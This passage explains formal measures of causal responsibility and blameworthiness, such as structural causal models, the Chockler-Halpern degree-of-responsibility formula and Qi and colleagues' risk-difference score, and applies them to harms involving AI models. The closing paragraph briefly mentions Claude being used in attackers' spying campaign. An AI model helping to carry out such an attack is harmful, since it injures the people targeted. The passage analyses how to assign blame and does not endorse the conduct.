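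Computer scientists have used structural causal models to try to make such judgements more consistent. These models describe a situation as a set of variables, with an equation for how each depends on the others. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses a definition of cause that extends the but-for test by allowing the analyst to hold some facts as they actually were while changing the suspected cause.

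The soldier whom a machine gun killed just before a shell exploded in the same trench shows how this works:

shell kills soldier = shell explodes ∧ bullet misses

soldier dies = bullet hits ∨ shell kills soldier

The bullet hit, so the shell did not kill the soldier. If we suppose only that the bullet missed, the shell kills the soldier instead, and the bullet fails the but-for test. If we also hold fixed the fact that the shell did not kill the soldier, the soldier lives, so the bullet is a cause.

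Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a degree of responsibility in 2004:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (1 + k)

Here k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the factor. In a vote of 6 to 5, each voter on the winning side has a degree of 1, because any one of them could have reversed the result. In a vote of 11 to 0, five others would have to switch before one voter could reverse the result, so each voter has a degree of 1/6.

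If an attack needed a model and three other components, each of the four has a degree of responsibility of 1. Degrees of responsibility, like attributable fractions, therefore need not add up to 1. If two models each supplied a complete plan and the attacker used both, each has a degree of 1/2. With five such models, each would have a degree of 1/5. A company's degree of responsibility could thus fall because its competitors had given the same dangerous help, but that would not excuse the company any more than it excuses either of Parfit's two shooters.

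Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, measure blameworthiness by how much an action raises the probability of a bad outcome:

blameworthiness = max(0, P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | reference action))

This formula gives a risk difference, with negative values set to zero. Suppose the chance of a harm is 5% if a company releases a model without safeguards, 2% if it releases the model with them, and 1% if it doesn't release the model. Releasing it without safeguards scores three percentage points compared with the safer release and four compared with no release. The formula doesn't determine which comparison is fair.

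Qi and colleagues also reduce the score if the action saves money or effort. When they assign responsibility for a particular mistake, they consider what each party ought to have known. If an AI fails to ask a person to check a doubtful decision, Qi and colleagues hold the AI and the designers of the checking system responsible, even if the person would have made the same mistake. This rule may be good for encouraging careful design, but it can make someone responsible for an outcome that better conduct would not have changed.

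All these methods need a list of the relevant variables, and equations or probabilities for how they affect each other. To explain a particular event, an analyst also needs to know what happened. Beckers and colleagues' definition of harm requires a default level of wellbeing to compare the outcome with, and they accept that people may disagree about what that level should be. Anthropic's logs could supply many facts about what Claude did in the spying campaign. But nobody can re-run the campaign, as Du and Chen re-run robot accidents, to find out what the attackers would have done without Claude.
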